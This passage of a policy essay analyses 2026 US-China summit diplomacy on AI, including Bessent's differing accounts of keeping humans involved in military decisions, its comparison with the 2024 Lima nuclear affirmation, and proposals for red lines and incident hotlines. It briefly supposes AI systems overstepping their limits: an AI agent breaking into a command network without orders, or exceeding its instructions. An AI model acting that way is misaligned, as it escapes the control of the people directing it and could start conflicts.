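Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between the two governments, but it gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from "non-state actors", meaning groups such as terrorists and criminals. Neither the ministry nor Bessent mentioned nuclear weapons in describing the dialogue.

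Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but the first session seems to have taken place after about 18. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges on AI during consultations on economic and trade issues. The setting matters because the people who negotiate tariffs rarely deal with missile warning. Sullivan had handled the Lima sentence as a national security matter, whereas the Treasury secretary was due to lead the American side in September.

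The published agenda was also about other dangers. American officials wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and had raised the idea of AI companies in both countries policing themselves, according to a Reuters report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Shortly before the talks, China's state broadcaster asked Washington in a post to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. Many analysts took this to be a Chinese condition for the talks. Human control of nuclear weapons would easily have met that condition, since neither country's companies gain or lose anything from it.

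Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet on the summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with another exchange by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry reported plans for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These reports of the two governments' accounts mention nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran and North Korea.

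The incident channel is the most practical AI agreement the two governments have reached since Lima, and it could help in a case the affirmation doesn't cover. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese command network without orders, Washington would have an official way to tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered the intrusion. But the channel doesn't require either government to keep a human in control of anything, and neither has said publicly who would answer a call.

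Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its technology to China. The Lima sentence neither slows any AI project nor discloses any technology, so his remarks don't explain why it was missing from the summit's results. It's quite possible that neither side proposed including it.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

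Bessent gave a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before the presidents met again. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). So human control was already on the American agenda, though as a principle for AI in general.

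The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC what they had agreed, and The Straits Times quotes three versions from the interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

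The three versions differ a good deal. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing which way to turn, while the other two cover only major actions. The phrase "decisions that SI makes" implies that the machine decides, with some human involvement, which is close to the opposite of human control. Bessent was talking on television and probably didn't intend these distinctions, but his varying wording suggests that the presidents hadn't agreed on a sentence he could repeat.

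In Beijing's English readout, reproduced in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should prevent the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI is always under human control". That sentence doesn't mention weapons or military decisions. Beijing attributes it only to Xi, whereas in the Lima readout it attributed the nuclear sentence to both presidents.

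Xi had used almost the same words about the risks of AI in general earlier in 2026, when he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up. Since he uses the phrase with different audiences, it is weak evidence of a new bargain with Trump, though it suggests that he would have had no trouble agreeing with what Bessent described.

The American government was slower to publish anything. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, noted that Washington had yet to release its own account of the talks. The following week, the American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.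 Neither government seems to have published an explanation since.

Bessent may have described Xi's general remark about human control as an agreement about the armed forces, the obvious place to apply it. Or the presidents may have discussed military decisions and Beijing left that out of its readout. Beijing did something similar in 2024, when it omitted the sentence on military AI from its Lima readout, then included it in a spokesperson's statement hours later. Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the meeting, so he is a better witness than an official who heard about it afterwards. But he also had a reason to present the trip as a success, and he called the agreement one of its major achievements.

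The first explanation seems somewhat more likely because it accounts for both Bessent's shifting words and the Chinese readout. It would also mean that the presidents agreed in conversation but did not negotiate a commitment.

### How it compares with Lima

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, Bessent's account | Shenzhen, Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What humans keep | control | involvement | control |
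| Over what | the decision to use nuclear weapons | military decisions, or major military actions | AI |
| Whose position | both presidents | both presidents | Xi |
| Where it appears | both governments' readouts | a television interview | one government's readout |

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers far more than the Lima affirmation. It could apply to a conventional attack on an airfield or a large cyberattack on a nuclear command system. But its wording is weaker, because a general who switches on an autonomous system and leaves it unsupervised has been "involved" in what it does, though it would be strange to say that he controls it.

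The word "major" causes a different problem, because the importance of a military action is often clear only afterwards. Suppose an autonomous vessel sinks a patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait. This would be a minor engagement between small craft unless it started a war, and by then it would be too late to require human approval.

Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on its recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions belong to humans. He thinks governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and should work these out "before paying a terrible price".

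Both accounts of Shenzhen cover the decision to use nuclear weapons by implication, because a nuclear strike is a major military action and AI that remains under human control can't launch one by itself. Neither account repeats the Lima affirmation, though, so a government that wanted to rely on a text would still have to use the 2024 readouts.

The two governments kept talking about AI despite their competition over chips. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis. Two years earlier, the Chinese delegation in Geneva had turned quickly to export controls, and Xi had criticised them in Lima. This time Beijing left export controls out of its readout but kept the line on human control. Chinese ministries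 objected to the rule separately, so Beijing had not dropped the complaint, but it seems more willing than in 2024 to discuss AI safety without settling the chip dispute first.

### A nuclear text that leaves out AI

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point joint declaration. In the fourth point, they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence on nuclear war and promised to hold a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI or human control.

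This is a stronger kind of document than the Lima affirmation because it is a single text issued in the names of all three presidents. It also included Russia, which the State Department had asked in 2024 for a statement on human control. Adding the Lima sentence to it would have made human control a joint position of the three largest nuclear powers. It isn't known whether anyone suggested this. Russia had opposed broader texts on AI and nuclear command, but so had the United States, and the Lima wording is much narrower.

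Analysts called the declaration vague, and the nuclear dialogue has no published date or agenda. If the dialogue takes place, it would be a better forum for discussing the Lima affirmation than an AI dialogue led by a finance minister, because the officials attending would presumably know more about nuclear forces.

China and the United States also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Xi applies the term to the whole relationship, including trade, drugs and Taiwan, so the plan need not address nuclear weapons.

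The White House had promised an exchange in the SI Dialogue by November. The Korea Times took this to mean the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that the presidents would advance the dialogue there. No separate session in November seems to have been reported.

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the Group of 20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that he did not expect major progress there and that stability would be enough.

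### Votes and conferences

China abstained on the December 2025 United Nations resolution on AI in nuclear command, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Sullivan had hoped to divide China from Russia on this subject, and the two did vote differently, but with the United States on Russia's side.

These votes don't contradict the affirmation, because the resolution covered whole command systems, and a government can reject it and still insist that a person make the final decision. But neither the United States nor China used the resolution to make the two presidents' affirmation a rule for other states.

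The United States also stepped back from the REAIM conferences on military AI. It endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in 2024, but neither it nor China endorsed the outcome document at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present did, down from 61 in Seoul.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended on 22 May, a week after Trump left Beijing, without agreement on a final document. According to Perry World House, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. The conference failed because of broader disputes, but as a result it produced no agreed position on AI in nuclear command. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February with nothing to replace it.

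At the UN, China has continued to state the general principle of human control. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a meeting in Geneva that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control, The Straits Times reports. His statement is broader than the Lima affirmation because it covers all weapons, but it doesn't specify how much control humans should have or at what stage.

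### Proposals for a next step

The most specific proposals come from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who wrote an American and a Chinese perspective for Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the Washington summit. Both belong to the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which had discussed human control of nuclear launch before the Lima meeting.

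Sisson wants only humans to have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure, because an AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. The first restates the Lima principle as a prohibition, which is stronger than affirming a "need" for human control. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems, and he wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of automation, as the Lima sentence now allows.

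A definition of human control would be useful but hard to agree on, because each government would have to reveal something about how much it plans to automate, and a vague phrase leaves both free to decide for themselves. They could instead start with a few cases, such as whether a leader controls a decision if he has seen only one option. Agreement on several cases would narrow the meaning of the phrase even without a general definition.

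Jiang also suggests a military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September is similar, though neither government has said that the channel would connect the two armed forces.

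The existing military hotline gives reason to doubt that a channel would help in a crisis. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. In a nuclear crisis, the leaders might have only minutes. A channel would help only if Beijing authorised a duty officer in advance to say something simple, such as that China had not ordered the operation.

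The red lines could also discourage governments from using the hotline. A government that called to report an unauthorised AI attack on a command network would be admitting that it had crossed a red line, so it might keep quiet. The two countries could reduce this risk by agreeing that a prompt report counts in the reporting country's favour.

Neither government has endorsed Sisson's or Jiang's proposals, and it isn't obvious which American official would negotiate them. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department covers both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI, while the Treasury has led the talks with China.

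Before the Beijing summit, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, suggested that the two countries bring Britain, France and Russia into the Lima consensus, take the principle to the UN, and add detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Britain and France have already accepted a wider commitment than Lima, so the main gain among the five recognised nuclear powers would be Russia's agreement. The detailed rules would probably do more for safety than widening the consensus, because they could cover the warning data and advice that the Lima sentence leaves out.

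Stokes and Remler of CNAS wanted Trump, while in Beijing, to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and then have working-level experts establish what the principle requires in practice. They also wanted talks on conventional weapons, citing risks such as an AI system launching a cyberattack on the wrong target or one country's drone ship colliding with another's. They suggested that, over time, the two presidents could update the principles in the American declaration on military AI, which 54 other countries support, and tell their armed forces to work out the details.

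Six months later, the presidents had apparently moved on to conventional weapons without reaffirming the nuclear statement or involving the experts. This is a poor order, because nuclear use is the easiest case to define and the two governments had already agreed on wording for it, whereas conventional weapons include thousands of systems that both armed forces are automating. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications might still give officers a place to discuss such cases.

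Researchers at Perry World House doubt that Cold War arms control can work for three nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. They want to use the interest in AI safety to make progress on nuclear risk, and have started a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. They see an advantage in the fact that much AI comes from private companies, so some of the standards and testing methods are public. Two governments can refer to a published test in an agreement more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

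So far the interest in AI has not extended to nuclear weapons. The 2026 talks dealt with hackers, non-state groups and incidents, and the presidents put their nuclear commitments in a separate declaration. Perry World House's approach would need someone to bring the two subjects back together, as officials did when they included a sentence about nuclear weapons in the Lima paragraph on AI.
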